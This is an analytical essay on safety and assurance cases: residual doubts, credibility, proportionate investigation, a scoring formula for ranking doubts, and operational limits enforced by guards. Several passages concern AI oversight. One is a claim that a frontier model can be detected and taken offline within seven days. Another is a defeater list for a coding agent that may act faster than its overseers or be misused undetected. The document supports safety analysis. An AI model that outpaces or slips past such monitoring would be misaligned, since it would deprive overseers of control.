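The rules normally treat a claim with nothing beneath it as unsupported, but they treat it as true if its author marks it as an assumption and gives a justification. The quality of the justification does not affect the calculation. Reviewers are supposed to read the justification and attach a defeater if they find it weak.

Two teams might both assume that nothing blocks the radio link, one after a month of measurements and the other after five minutes looking at a map. If nobody objects, both assumptions count as true. How thoroughly an assumption is examined therefore depends on who reads it and how hard they look. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites a missile defence system where an external review found a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved in the review partly attributed this to the reviewers' different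 mindset, since they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby considered giving reviewers a box to tick when they agree with a justification. They decided instead to presume agreement and have reviewers attach defeaters when they disagree, because a defeater records the reason. That record is useful, but ticked boxes would at least have shown which assumptions somebody had approved and which nobody had read.

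Evaluators are expected to confirm the justifications. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) suggest that evaluators finish with a "sentencing statement" explaining, among other things, how they explored doubts and what evidence could have disproved the case. Bloomfield and Rushby are wary of measuring diligence by the number of resolved defeaters, because a team can raise that number by adding trivial variations. They would judge a search for defeaters as engineers judge a hazard analysis, by the method's record and the care taken in applying it.

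Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a better way to record some assumptions. Suppose engineers design a system to survive two faults, and experience suggests that it will never meet more than two. They can write this down as an assumption, or they can attach a defeater saying that a third fault might occur and accept it as a residual doubt. The top claim keeps its support either way, but Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the defeater because recording the doubt acknowledges the concern more explicitly and means that somebody has to assess the risk. If safety-case authors did this for every contextual assumption, far fewer would go unexamined, but it would require many more risk assessments.

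Some assumptions are useful even though everyone knows they are not strictly true. Treating the wind as steady for a whole minute is wrong, but may be close enough for estimating how long the battery lasts. *Understanding* (2026) calls such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods", a term from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, and proposes justifying them through side-claims and assessments of confidence. A reviewer should ask whether these assumptions are true enough for the decision.

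### When is a doubt credible?

Nobody can examine every conceivable doubt, so the standard covers only credible ones that could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasibility their "stopping criterion", but in practice the work stops when people no longer find the remaining doubts credible. Rushby comes closest to giving a test of credibility. He first requires that no new information would change the evaluation, then relaxes this to the more realistic condition that "we cannot imagine any". Taken literally, this makes the stopping point depend on what the team can imagine. A team that had never thought of 29 February could have met the criterion with the leap-year defect still in its program.

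Rare weather is a fairly easy test of the criterion. Suppose freezing drizzle falls on the drone's route on about one day in 5,000, or once every 14 years. Ice on the rotors could bring the drone down, so the doubt could change the decision. An engineer from a warm country may never think of it, while a helicopter pilot might raise it early on. Once somebody has raised it, the weather records make it hard to dismiss. The criterion gives a clear answer about rare weather that someone has thought of, but it doesn't help with rare weather that nobody has considered.

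The criterion is harder to apply to doubts about user behaviour. Suppose a reviewer suspects that the drone's pilots will start to ignore wind warnings after months of false ones. Nobody has used the system yet, so there are no records to check. One colleague calls the doubt speculation, while another says people always do this with alarms. Applying the same criterion, the first colleague can sign the safety case in good conscience, but the second cannot.

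Chen's memorandum helps explain such disagreements. It defends epistemic contextualism, the view that the meaning of "know" depends partly on who is speaking. In Chen's example, John studies reviews and crash tests before buying a car, and says he knows it is safe. Jeanine, who designed part of the car's safety system, says neither of them knows this. Chen argues that both can be right, because knowing something means having ruled out the relevant alternatives, and many more ways for a car to fail are relevant to a safety engineer than to a buyer. "Credible" seems to work in much the same way.

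If so, the two colleagues may really disagree about how wide a range of possibilities the team should consider. Contextualism doesn't settle that. Chen says a wider range seems better when lives are at stake, but the cost of greater certainty may outweigh the small reduction in risk. Chen sees bringing developers and regulators to a common standard as one purpose of regulation. According to a summary Chen quotes, American rules for civil aircraft require them to work safely in "expected and foreseeable conditions". "Foreseeable" is hardly more precise than "credible", but the manufacturer has to agree with the regulator on what the word covers, so it can't stop just because its own engineers can't think of any more possibilities. Chen also warns that rules can be incomplete and give the public false confidence.

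### The cost, and the reply that minor doubts can be accepted

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that indefeasibility is very demanding. It can look impractical for doubts about the environment, because settling a doubt about a rare condition may take a lot of exposure. They reply that a team can explicitly accept minor doubts once it has assessed the risk, meaning the likelihood of harm multiplied by its consequences. The estimate need not be exact if the risk is well below the threshold.

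They grade residual risks by severity. A significant risk is above the threshold on its own, so the team must eliminate or reduce it. A minor risk is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it: "10 might be OK, but not 100". If the team can keep the number and combined severity of a class of minor risks below the threshold, that class is manageable. Negligible risks stay below the threshold even in large numbers. Only manageable and negligible risks may remain at the final assessment.

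Suppose the drone's operator tolerates 20 crashes per million flights from all accepted doubts together, and each minor doubt could add at most one. Ten such doubts would add at most 10, which is within the limit, but a hundred could add 100.

The reply works well for freezing drizzle. If drizzle affects 1 flight in 5,000 and ice brings down all of those flights, there will be 200 crashes per million flights, which is far too many. If the drone survives 99 out of 100 encounters with ice, the figure falls to 2. By the earlier formula for rare conditions, about 300 runs in an icing chamber without a failure would support that survival rate at 95% confidence, provided conditions in the chamber resemble the real weather. If drizzle affected only 1 flight in a million, the team could accept the doubt without testing, because even certain failure would add just one crash per million flights.

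It works much less well for the pilots who may ignore warnings. The team has no figure for how often they will do so. It could assume they always will, but if the wind exceeds the drone's limit on one day in 20, the resulting risk is too high to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby face a similar problem with software tools that produce warnings for people to check. The consequences of wrongly dismissing a warning are very hard to estimate, and the best they can suggest is to collect statistics on how reliable the checkers are. The team would probably do better to make the drone land automatically in strong wind.

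Accepting a doubt therefore takes little extra evidence when the condition is known to be very rare or the harm is small. Otherwise the team may need much of the evidence it hoped to do without. The decision also still depends on judgement, because Bloomfield and Rushby would for now leave both the risks and the threshold to "best-efforts expert review".

### Doubts beyond the developer's control

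Bloomfield and Rushby recognise three kinds of residual doubt. A "deductiveness" doubt is a doubt about whether the lower claims fully guarantee the higher one, as when an argument covers two faults and a third might occur. An "evidential" doubt concerns the evidence. An "interior" doubt concerns a step of reasoning that is logically valid but may not apply in this case. If every step guarantees its conclusion and everything the argument starts from is true, the claim must be true. They conclude that

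P(claim is false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts),

provided that the team has identified all the doubts.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests that these three kinds may not be enough for advanced AI. It proposes a fourth, "contextual doubt", for external factors and uncertainties in the environment that the developer cannot control but that significantly affect safety. The paper links the idea to the operational design domain and calls its analysis preliminary.

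The proposal does address a gap. An assumption is neither an item of evidence nor a step of reasoning, so it is unclear which term of the formula covers a false assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby can avoid the problem by recording the concern as a defeater. They attribute their example of the third fault to uncertainty in the environment and class it as a deductiveness doubt. The new category might still be useful in practice because it would identify the doubts for which the developer needs evidence from outside the company.

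The same paper raises a more serious difficulty, using a safety case for a frontier AI model whose top claim is that deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Developers cannot test the model for types of attack that nobody has thought of, so the case relies on detecting them after release. One claim is that the company can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. To accept a remaining doubt about whether detection will be fast enough, the team has to estimate how likely a missed attack is and how much harm it would do, yet by definition nobody has foreseen the attack. The paper suggests greater resilience as one possible solution.

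Older industries also face hazards that nobody has foreseen. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that no one can know that a list of hazards is complete. In their view, such a case amounts to a claim that its writers know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe. They would support the list with evidence of diligent hazard analysis by a well-accepted method. That is reasonable for airliners, where such methods have a long record, but frontier AI has no comparable record. Bloomfield and Rushby say their 2024 paper mainly addresses traditional systems such as flight control and nuclear power.

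### A list of defeaters for an AI coding agent

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, include a list of defeaters for a draft safety case. The case is for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The list has 18 defeaters and gives the category, target, status and severity of each. One defeater is superseded, because the authors replaced the claim it attacked. The other 17 are open or unresolved. Six defeaters have a high severity, in one case only for one branch of the argument, and ten are moderate. These four give an idea of the entries:

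| Doubt | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The AI may act faster than its overseers can respond | Acknowledged, unresolved | High |
| The case does not explain how it arrived at its target of 1 in 10,000 | Open | Moderate |
| Continued use of the agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways | Open | High; more evidence or better arguments cannot solve it |
| Safety and security teams may use the agent in forbidden ways without detection | Open | Moderate; monitoring might solve it |

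The grades include "moderate" and "high", which Assurance 2.0 does not use. One defeater has the status "addressed, unresolved", although in Assurance 2.0 "addressed" means the team has already fixed the problem. A reader therefore cannot tell from the list alone which doubts the company might eventually accept. Barrett and colleagues say the case is still too immature for an assessment of residual doubts.

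Leaving 17 doubts open does not break Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, because the rule applies to the decision to deploy the agent, and the company is still deciding whether to keep investing in the safety case and the controls. But the doubt about employees would be a problem even in a finished case. If "high" corresponds to "significant", the company is not allowed to accept it as a residual doubt, and Barrett and colleagues think that no further evidence or argument would settle it. The company would have to change how its staff use the agent or do without it.

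## The view that effort should be proportionate to what an answer is worth

A drone team with forty doubts and money for ten investigations has to choose which doubts to investigate. On this view, it should spend most on the doubts whose answers could change what it does, and little or nothing on the others. Bloomfield and Rushby also let a team leave small doubts open, but only after somebody has identified each one and assessed its risk. Supporters of proportionate effort instead begin by asking how much work a doubt deserves.

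### Proportion in existing safety practice

British regulators already apply this idea to risk. Operators must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The courts have long held that operators may decline a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, so the principle favours safety rather than weighing cost and benefit equally. In its guidance on spaceflight, the UK Civil Aviation Authority expects applicants to comply with the regulations, follow recognised good practice and consider further ways to reduce risk. For risks in what it calls the tolerable region, they must show clearly that doing more is not reasonably practicable. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *System Safety Risk Management* (2019), a project may choose the methods that suit its system, as long as it justifies the choice in the safety case report.

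In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011) extend ALARP from risks to gaps in what people know about them, such as a doubt about wind or fog. They call these gaps "assurance deficits" and, in effect, ask a team to be as confident as is reasonably practicable. They accept that a team can rarely close every deficit, because it could often go on generating evidence forever. The effort spent on a deficit should therefore reflect the risk that comes with it. Experts judge this risk by how likely the assertion in doubt is to be false, and how much its falsity would damage the safety argument.

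In the insulin pump argument, the absence of tampering reports is used to judge how likely tampering is, and the pump's internal checks are used to judge how much damage it could do.

Hawkins and colleagues list four ways to deal with a deficit: change the design, limit the conditions of use, add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, or gather more evidence for the confidence argument. The first two can be attractive for doubts about the environment because they do not require anyone to learn more about it. For example, a team unsure about gusts near tall buildings can keep the drone away from tall buildings. Hawkins and colleagues also concede that a large case may contain too many assertions to defend individually. They would start with those behind the most important reductions in risk, and they warn authors to be careful about what they leave out.

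Standards apply a coarser version of the same judgement. DO-178C sorts aircraft software into levels according to how bad a failure would be. According to slides by Rushby (2017), developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B, 62 at Level C and 26 at Level D. The number requiring an independent check falls faster, from 33 at Level A to 5 at Level D. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that Level D takes less work partly because developers need only high-level requirements. Developers must therefore justify one large step from those requirements to the program instead of two smaller ones, which leaves less confidence in the result. IEC 61508, for programmable electronic systems, and ISO 26262, for cars, also have graded levels.

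These levels tell a team how much rigour a system or component needs. They don't tell it which of forty doubts to examine first.

### An order for investigating doubts

Forty doubts would be few for an assurance case. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) lists the sizes of six published arguments, which had between 45 and 153 defeaters each and 99 on average.

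*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes an order for working through such a list of defeaters. Under this proposal, a team must still settle or accept every defeater, so the order only determines when the team examines each one. But a team that finds a fatal flaw in the first month can stop and redesign before spending resources on the other investigations. If the system is already in service, finding the flaw sooner also shortens the time people are exposed to the danger.

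The procedure has three steps:

1. Investigate the doubts that threaten the logical soundness of the argument, such as those aimed at a reasoning step.
2. Investigate the doubts that, if confirmed, would force the team to restructure the argument or make wide changes to the system.
3. Give each remaining doubt a score, and start with the highest.

The score is

(w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort).

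Probability is the team's estimate of the chance that investigation will sustain the doubt. Impact is the rise in confidence in the top claim if investigation refutes the doubt. Effort is a relative judgement of the work required. All three are between 0 and 1, and the team chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ in advance.

The formula doesn't account for when resources are available or where a doubt sits in the argument. If a test facility or an expert is available for only a few weeks, the team should use those weeks for the doubts that need them. The team should generally address doubts near the top of the argument first, because a change there may make the lower ones irrelevant.

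### The seven-day shutdown example

The worked example returns to the claim that a company can detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The claim allows one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for shutting the model down. Each of these three parts rests on evidence and on a side-claim that the evidence is suitable. A further side-claim justifies inferring the seven-day claim from the three parts. The example gives each of these seven items a hypothetical confidence value.

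| Part of the argument | Confidence from evidence | Confidence in side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The company updates the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The company takes the model offline within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| The three parts together establish the seven-day claim | none | 0.8 | 0.80 |

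If the items are independent and the claim needs all of them, confidence in the claim is the product:

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.80 = 0.174.

Limited attention has to be divided between two defeaters. D1 is the doubt that monitoring will catch attacks in time, since some past attacks of new types, carried out without AI, went unnoticed for many weeks. D2 is the doubt that managers will follow the shutdown protocol when under pressure to keep the model online. D2 is a contextual defeater because it challenges the side-claim that a successful test of the protocol represents real conditions.

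The paper measures the impact of D1 by supposing that refuting it would raise the confidence from evidence in the first row from 0.6 to 0.85. Confidence in the seven-day claim then rises from 0.174 to 0.247. For D2, the paper supposes a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 in the confidence from evidence in the third row, which raises confidence in the claim from 0.174 to 0.196. The paper rounds the totals before subtracting, so it gives the impacts as 0.08 and 0.03 instead of 0.073 and 0.022.

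The authors judge that neither doubt belongs in the first two steps, so both get a score. They put the probability of D1 at 0.75 and its effort at 0.6, and the probability of D2 at 0.65 and its effort at 0.8. With all weights equal to 1, the scores are

D1: (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38

D2: (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85.

The team therefore investigates the monitoring first and the managers second.

### Testing the score

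The example is simple enough to rework by hand. None of the calculations below is in the paper, although they start from its figures.

Even if the team became certain that managers would ignore the protocol, the score for D2 would rise only to (1 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 1.29, which is still below 1.38. With these weights and the other inputs unchanged, no estimate of D2's probability can put it first. The team would instead have to cut its estimate of the effort from 0.8 to below about 0.49.

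This makes sense if a team intends to stop and redesign as soon as it confirms any doubt, and so wants to confirm one with the least effort. If the team starts with D1, it spends 0.6 and has a 25% chance of having to go on to D2, so its expected effort is 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.80. If it starts with D2, its expected effort is 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 1.01. When doubts are independent, checking them from the highest ratio of probability to effort to the lowest always minimises expected effort. With equal weights, impact is so small in the example that the score is close to this ratio, so the score works well for such a team.

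This approach needs effort scores that are proportional to the actual work, so a score of 0.8 has to mean a third more work than 0.6. Ruling out a failure on 1 foggy trip in 100 takes about 300 trips, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000, so if the second investigation has an effort score of 1, the first should have 0.01. People who rate effort by feel between 0 and 1 may well not spread their scores that widely, which would make the largest investigations seem to need less work than they do.

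A single figure for effort also doesn't show that confirming a doubt can take much less work than refuting it. If there is a 65% chance that a car fails on 1 foggy trip in 100, and otherwise it never fails in fog, then confirming the doubt takes about 100 trips on average and refuting it takes 30,000. The expected number of trips is roughly 0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 30,000 = 10,565, about a third of the number needed to refute the doubt.

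The weight on effort, w₃, does not affect the ranking, because it multiplies the denominator of every score. Doubling it, for example, halves every score. The paper suggests that a team with few resources may be more sensitive to effort, and it includes weights so that teams can reflect such differences. But a team that wants effort to count for more would have to change the formula, for instance by squaring the effort.

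The impact of D2 has a more specific problem. The paper lists a side-claim as the target of D2, but the calculation raises the confidence from evidence and leaves the side-claim at 0.7. Raising the side-claim from 0.7 to 1 instead gives

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.249,

a gain of about 0.075, which is as large as the gain for D1. The comparison is generous to D2, because the figure for D1 stops at 0.85. If that figure also rose to 1, the gain for D1 would be 0.116. The correction doesn't change the order, since D2 would still score only about 0.91. But it more than doubles the measured impact of the one contextual doubt in the example, and in a closer contest it could matter.

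The probabilities are also hard to reconcile with the confidence figures. If there is a 65% chance that managers would ignore the protocol, and the test would then be unrepresentative, confidence in the side-claim can't be more than 0.35, but the example has 0.7. The mismatch arises because the authors calculated their baseline without considering the defeaters. As a result, the gain starts from a level of confidence that is inconsistent with the 65% estimate.

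D2 probably should not have reached the scoring step. It was scored because it supposedly doesn't affect a reasoning step. But D2 is a doubt about a side-claim, and the purpose of a side-claim is to make a step of the argument valid. If managers behave differently in a real emergency, the conclusion doesn't follow even if the drill went perfectly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, remark that conditions of this kind are often the main source of residual doubt. On that reading, D2 belongs in step one, ahead of D1.

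The same uncertainty affects contextual doubts in general. A doubt about an assumption near the top of the argument often qualifies for step two, and the team should then investigate it early, however much effort that takes. If the team decides that the consequences are fairly local, the doubt drops to step three, where it moves towards the end of the list because it takes so much effort to investigate. A drone team might examine a doubt about gusts among the first or among the last, depending on whether somebody calls the necessary changes "wide".

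Finally, the numerator adds two quantities that shouldn't be added. With probability p, the doubt is true and the team avoids some harm by finding out. With probability 1 − p, the doubt is false and the team gains confidence. The expected gain in confidence from refuting D1 is therefore 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02, but the score adds the full 0.08 to p, the probability that this gain will not happen. No term represents the harm, so two doubts with the same probability, effort and effect on confidence get the same score even if one could lead to a loss of a thousand dollars and the other to a thousand deaths.

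The paper acknowledges that the inputs are subjective and recommends testing how sensitive the order is to the weights. It also assumes that defeaters are independent, but explains that this could fail because one doubt may be more likely if another is true, one investigation may answer both, or fixing one problem may make the other irrelevant. In the example, a realistic exercise could test the monitoring and the managers together, so ranking them would make little sense. The paper leaves the method for handling such cases to future work.

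Gohar and colleagues use cards instead of a score. Each card has space for a doubt's severity, likelihood and potential impact, and the reasons for pursuing or dismissing it. A team may compare doubts using a matrix or scale from its own field. The cards don't rank doubts automatically, but a reviewer can see why the team left a doubt alone. Gohar and colleagues warn that practitioners may concentrate on low-impact issues and overlook systemic ones, making the case look more robust than it is. A formula that divides by effort may make this worse, because it ranks doubts higher when they are easy to settle.

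### Where the confidence figures come from

The impact term depends on carrying numerical confidence from the bottom of the argument to the top. The example does this with a product. A more cautious method, the sum of doubts, adds up the doubts beneath a claim, where each doubt is 1 minus confidence. This gives a lower limit on confidence even when the items depend on each other. In the example, the seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the lower limit is −0.5, which the authors round up to zero. Refuting D1 would reduce the total to 1.25, and refuting D2 would reduce it to 1.4. The lower limit would still be zero in either case, so neither doubt would have any impact by this method.

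High confidence in the top claim requires extremely high confidence in every part. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calculates that 95% confidence in the seven-day claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven items, by either method. The published arguments that Diemert and Weber collected had, on average, 131 pieces of evidence and residual doubts. If that many items were independent and all necessary, each would need about 99.96% confidence to reach 95% overall.

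Oddly, the product can also rise when part of an argument is deleted. Removing the whole shutdown branch from the example raises confidence from 0.174 to 0.311, because there is one less thing to doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby noticed this effect and point out that the remaining argument would no longer prove its conclusion, so a separate check of the logic would catch the deletion. But the effect also penalises candour, because an author who states a contextual assumption as a side-claim with 90% confidence gets a lower final figure than one who leaves it unstated.

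Bloomfield and Rushby have since given up both methods for general use. In their newer method, the calculation depends on why a claim has several subclaims. The subclaims may deal with different circumstances, or they may support the same conclusion in different ways, as testing and analysis of the same program do. In the second case, confidence can rise from one level to the next instead of always falling. The older methods remain appropriate for some steps, and they seem reasonable for a claim that needs detection, revision and shutdown all to succeed.

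The newer method doesn't make the score usable, however, because the team has to resolve its defeaters before making the calculation. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calls a claim's figures "meaningless" while a defeater against it is open, yet the impact term uses those figures. *Assurance 2.0* suggested a more modest use of numbers in 2020. Assessors give claims exaggerated values, such as 95% for high confidence, 5% for low confidence and 1% for a worthless side-claim, and vary them to see where the largest effects are. A drone team could learn this way that its case depends far more on the gust assumption than on the accuracy of a battery gauge, without treating the 95% as a real estimate.

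*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) deals with assumptions more directly. It uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a statement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, adding up to 1. A person with some evidence for a claim and a little against it might have 0.6 belief, 0.3 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty. The method treats a claim that has an assumption as a conditional claim, "the system is safe if the assumption holds". To get an unconditional opinion, the assessor combines opinions about the claim if the assumption holds, the claim if it fails, and the assumption itself.

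The same idea in ordinary probability is

P(claim) = P(A) × P(claim if A) + P(not A) × P(claim if not A).

Suppose a team is 90% confident that gusts will be no stronger than forecast. The team is 95% confident that the drone can fly safely if that assumption holds, and 40% confident if it doesn't. Overall confidence is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895. Refuting the doubt about gusts would raise this to 0.95, a gain of 0.055. If the drone could not fly safely in stronger gusts, overall confidence would be 0.855 and the gain would be 0.095. The impact of a contextual doubt therefore depends on how likely the system is to remain safe when the assumption is false, which the seven-day example leaves out.

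In a small worked argument, Herd and colleagues varied their confidence in the assumption attached to the top goal and found that lower confidence in the assumption reduced confidence in the goal. They admit that several of their calculations require independent evidence, which is often unrealistic, as when several measurements use the same dataset. People also have to supply more opinions as the argument grows. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses related operators to represent how a challenge affects confidence in a claim, so a doubt can have its own degree of belief instead of being only open or closed.

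Diemert and Weber estimate that applying a numerical method to an argument of about 350 nodes would take 13, 14 or 26 hours, depending on the method. They modelled these hours instead of measuring them, allowing five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a reasoning step, with software supplying defaults for most of them. Scoring 99 defeaters on three inputs, at five minutes per input, would add about 25 hours. Five minutes seems optimistic for estimating the chance that managers will ignore a protocol. But even if the work took several times as long, it would take much less time than a winter of wind measurements, so the time needed is not a strong objection to ranking doubts.

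A better objection is that the figures may look more reliable than they are. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in assurance arguments and got implausible results from all of them by altering the proposals' own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby think their new method avoids these counterexamples, but they take the general worry seriously. They write that before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost, engineers were worried about seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. They also describe the opposite mistake. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which a number would have prevented.

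### Calculating what an answer is worth

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes how an executive might decide whether to deploy a system by listing the possible actions, valuing their consequences, estimating the probabilities and choosing the action with the greatest expected benefit. The paper doesn't apply this method to choosing which doubts to investigate, but the method extends easily to that choice. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for the amount by which learning something before a decision improves the expected result. An investigation is worthwhile if that amount is greater than its cost.

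Suppose a company doubts whether its managers would follow the shutdown protocol. If the doubt is true and the company deploys anyway, it will cause an expected loss of $100 million. Giving an independent authority control of the shutdown would cost $10 million and solve the problem. An investigation would cost $2 million and give a certain answer. These amounts are invented, and p is the probability that the doubt is true. The company has three options:

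- Deploy at once, with an expected cost of 100p million dollars.
- Pay for the independent authority at once, which costs 10 million.
- Investigate, and pay for the authority only if the doubt is true, with an expected cost of 2 + 10p million.

Investigating is better than deploying at once if 2 + 10p is less than 100p, so p must be above 2/90, or about 2.2%. It is better than paying for the authority at once if 2 + 10p is less than 10, so p must be below 80%.

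| Probability that the doubt is true | Deploy at once ($m) | Fix at once ($m) | Investigate first ($m) | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 2.1 | Deploy |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 3 | Investigate |
| 65% | 65 | 10 | 8.5 | Investigate |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 11 | Fix |

The investigation is most valuable at 10%, where the company would otherwise be indifferent between deploying and fixing. Above that, its value declines, because the company would fix the problem anyway and the answer can save it only the cost of the fix. But the three-step procedure's score keeps rising with probability, so a doubt that is almost certainly true is ranked first for investigation when the team should be repairing the system.

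With a loss L, a fix that costs F and an investigation that costs I, the limits are

I / (L − F) < p < 1 − I / F.

If the fix costs less than the investigation, the upper limit is below zero and investigating is never better than fixing. This may often be true of doubts about the environment. For the drone whose sensors disagreed in low sun, Gohar and colleagues record a fix that uses angles calculated before the flight to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun. That probably costs much less than finding out how the sensors behave in every kind of light. The fix isn't available on all drones, though, and some risk of missing another aircraft remains.

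Few investigations of the environment give a certain answer. A drill, for instance, would miss some managers who would ignore the protocol only in a real emergency. Suppose the investigation detects the problem in 80% of the cases where it exists and never raises a false alarm. When it misses the problem, the company deploys and suffers the loss. The expected cost of investigating becomes

2 + p × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100) = 2 + 28p.

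The investigation is now worthwhile only between about 2.8% and 29%. The lower limit has hardly changed, but the upper one has fallen much further. At the 65% that the earlier example gives for D2, investigating would cost an expected $20.2 million, so the company should spend $10 million on the independent authority without waiting for an answer.

Delay also narrows the range. If waiting for the result costs another $3 million in lost business, a perfect investigation is worthwhile only at probabilities between about 5.6% and 50%. Delay matters most for doubts about seasonal conditions such as fog or ice.

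The result also depends on whose losses count. If the company would pay only $20 million of the $100 million and strangers would bear the rest, the lower limit by the company's own accounts rises from 2.2% to 20%. A company could then follow the rule honestly and still ignore a doubt with a one-in-ten chance of being true. Regulators therefore have reason to decide which losses the company must include. They might also give safety extra weight, as ALARP does. If harm counted for three times its monetary value, the lower limit would fall to about 0.7%.

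When the possible loss is very large, proportionate effort comes close to the strict view. If the loss could be $10 billion, a $2 million investigation that gives a certain answer is better than deploying at once whenever the doubt has more than about a 0.02% chance of being true. Almost any doubt that a sensible person would call credible is more likely than that. The decision then depends on whether somebody can tell a probability of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. If the doubt is about how managers will behave in an emergency that has never happened, there is no record from which to estimate either.

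## The view that the permitted conditions should be narrowed and enforced

On this view, an assumption that would cost too much to prove should become a limit on the system's use. For example, a developer that cannot find out how well its driverless car copes with fog can keep the car out of fog. Hawkins and colleagues already listed restricting the conditions of use as a way to address a gap in a safety argument. The strongest supporters of limits also want a mechanism to enforce them while the system is running, because a warning in the manual does not prevent a car from driving into fog.

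### Turning an assumption into a limit

Suppose the car's safety case assumes that fog is rare on its routes. The developer can replace this assumption with the claim that the car stops in fog. The developer can't control the weather, but can build the car to stop in fog and test whether it does.

The change takes three steps:

1. State the limit as part of the operational design domain. "No fog" is too vague, but "no driving when visibility is below 150 metres" gives engineers something to measure. The international standard ISO 34503 offers a common vocabulary for such statements, covering the road and its surroundings, the weather, and other traffic.
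2. Detect when conditions go beyond the limit, using the car's own sensors, a weather service or a map.
3. Move to a safe state. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls this a "minimal risk condition". For a car, it usually means parking out of the way of traffic.

The developer needs separate evidence that the sensor measures visibility correctly, that the car reacts in time, that it can find somewhere to stop, and that stopping does not cause a crash. Engineers can gather much of this evidence on a test track with artificial fog, without waiting for natural fog.

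But some assumptions about the environment remain. Suppose the drone from the earlier example can't fly safely in gusts above 18 metres per second and needs 40 seconds to land. If gusts can strengthen by 0.1 metres per second every second, they can rise by 4 metres per second during the landing, so the drone has to start landing when they reach 14. If they can strengthen three times as fast, it has to start when they reach 6, and on many days it would hardly fly. The team therefore still needs to know how quickly gusts build up, though no longer how often strong ones occur.

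On 20 April 2026, an empty car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo changed the "approved scope of operation" to exclude conditions with a raised risk of floods on faster roads. It enforced this restriction through weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps while it worked on a permanent remedy.

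About a month later, another empty Waymo car got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta. The company used National Weather Service alerts to guide its response to floods, but Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reports that the car reached the water before the service had issued any. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* adds that the company's other internal triggers had not taken effect either. Waymo had stated a sensible limit, but the storm developed faster than the company could detect it.

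### Why safety engineers favour guards

Bloomfield and Rushby, who set a strict standard for open doubts, also make the best-developed argument for enforced limits. They call a region of operation in which a system stays safe a "viability domain". A "guard" is a relatively simple separate component that monitors the system and keeps it inside that region. In a nuclear plant, for example, engineers set limits on pressure, temperature, flow and nuclear activity, and a protection system acts on those few measurements without needing a detailed picture of the reactor core.

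A guard works best when a result is hard to produce but easy to check. Driving through a city means interpreting thousands of objects, while a visibility guard only compares one measurement with a threshold. Engineers can therefore examine the guard far more thoroughly than the driving software. Guards are especially attractive for machine learning because nobody understands in detail how a learned model works, and testing it from the outside gives only low confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby complained in 2024 that the AI safety frameworks they had examined relied on adjusting the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse.

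In his slides *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) describes the aim as simplifying the world so that engineers can model it. He contrasts trains with cars, presumably because tracks and signals rule out most of the situations a car might meet.

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", uses a similar idea. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer then tries to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups, and may restrict where and when the system operates to do so.

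Limiting the permitted conditions can protect against hazards that nobody has thought of, which neither settling doubts nor ranking them can do. A car that never uses freeways, for example, avoids every freeway hazard, known or unknown. Only broad limits have this advantage, because a narrow one, such as a rule against driving in fog, doesn't protect against an unknown hazard that occurs in sunshine.

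### Calculating the exposure that remains

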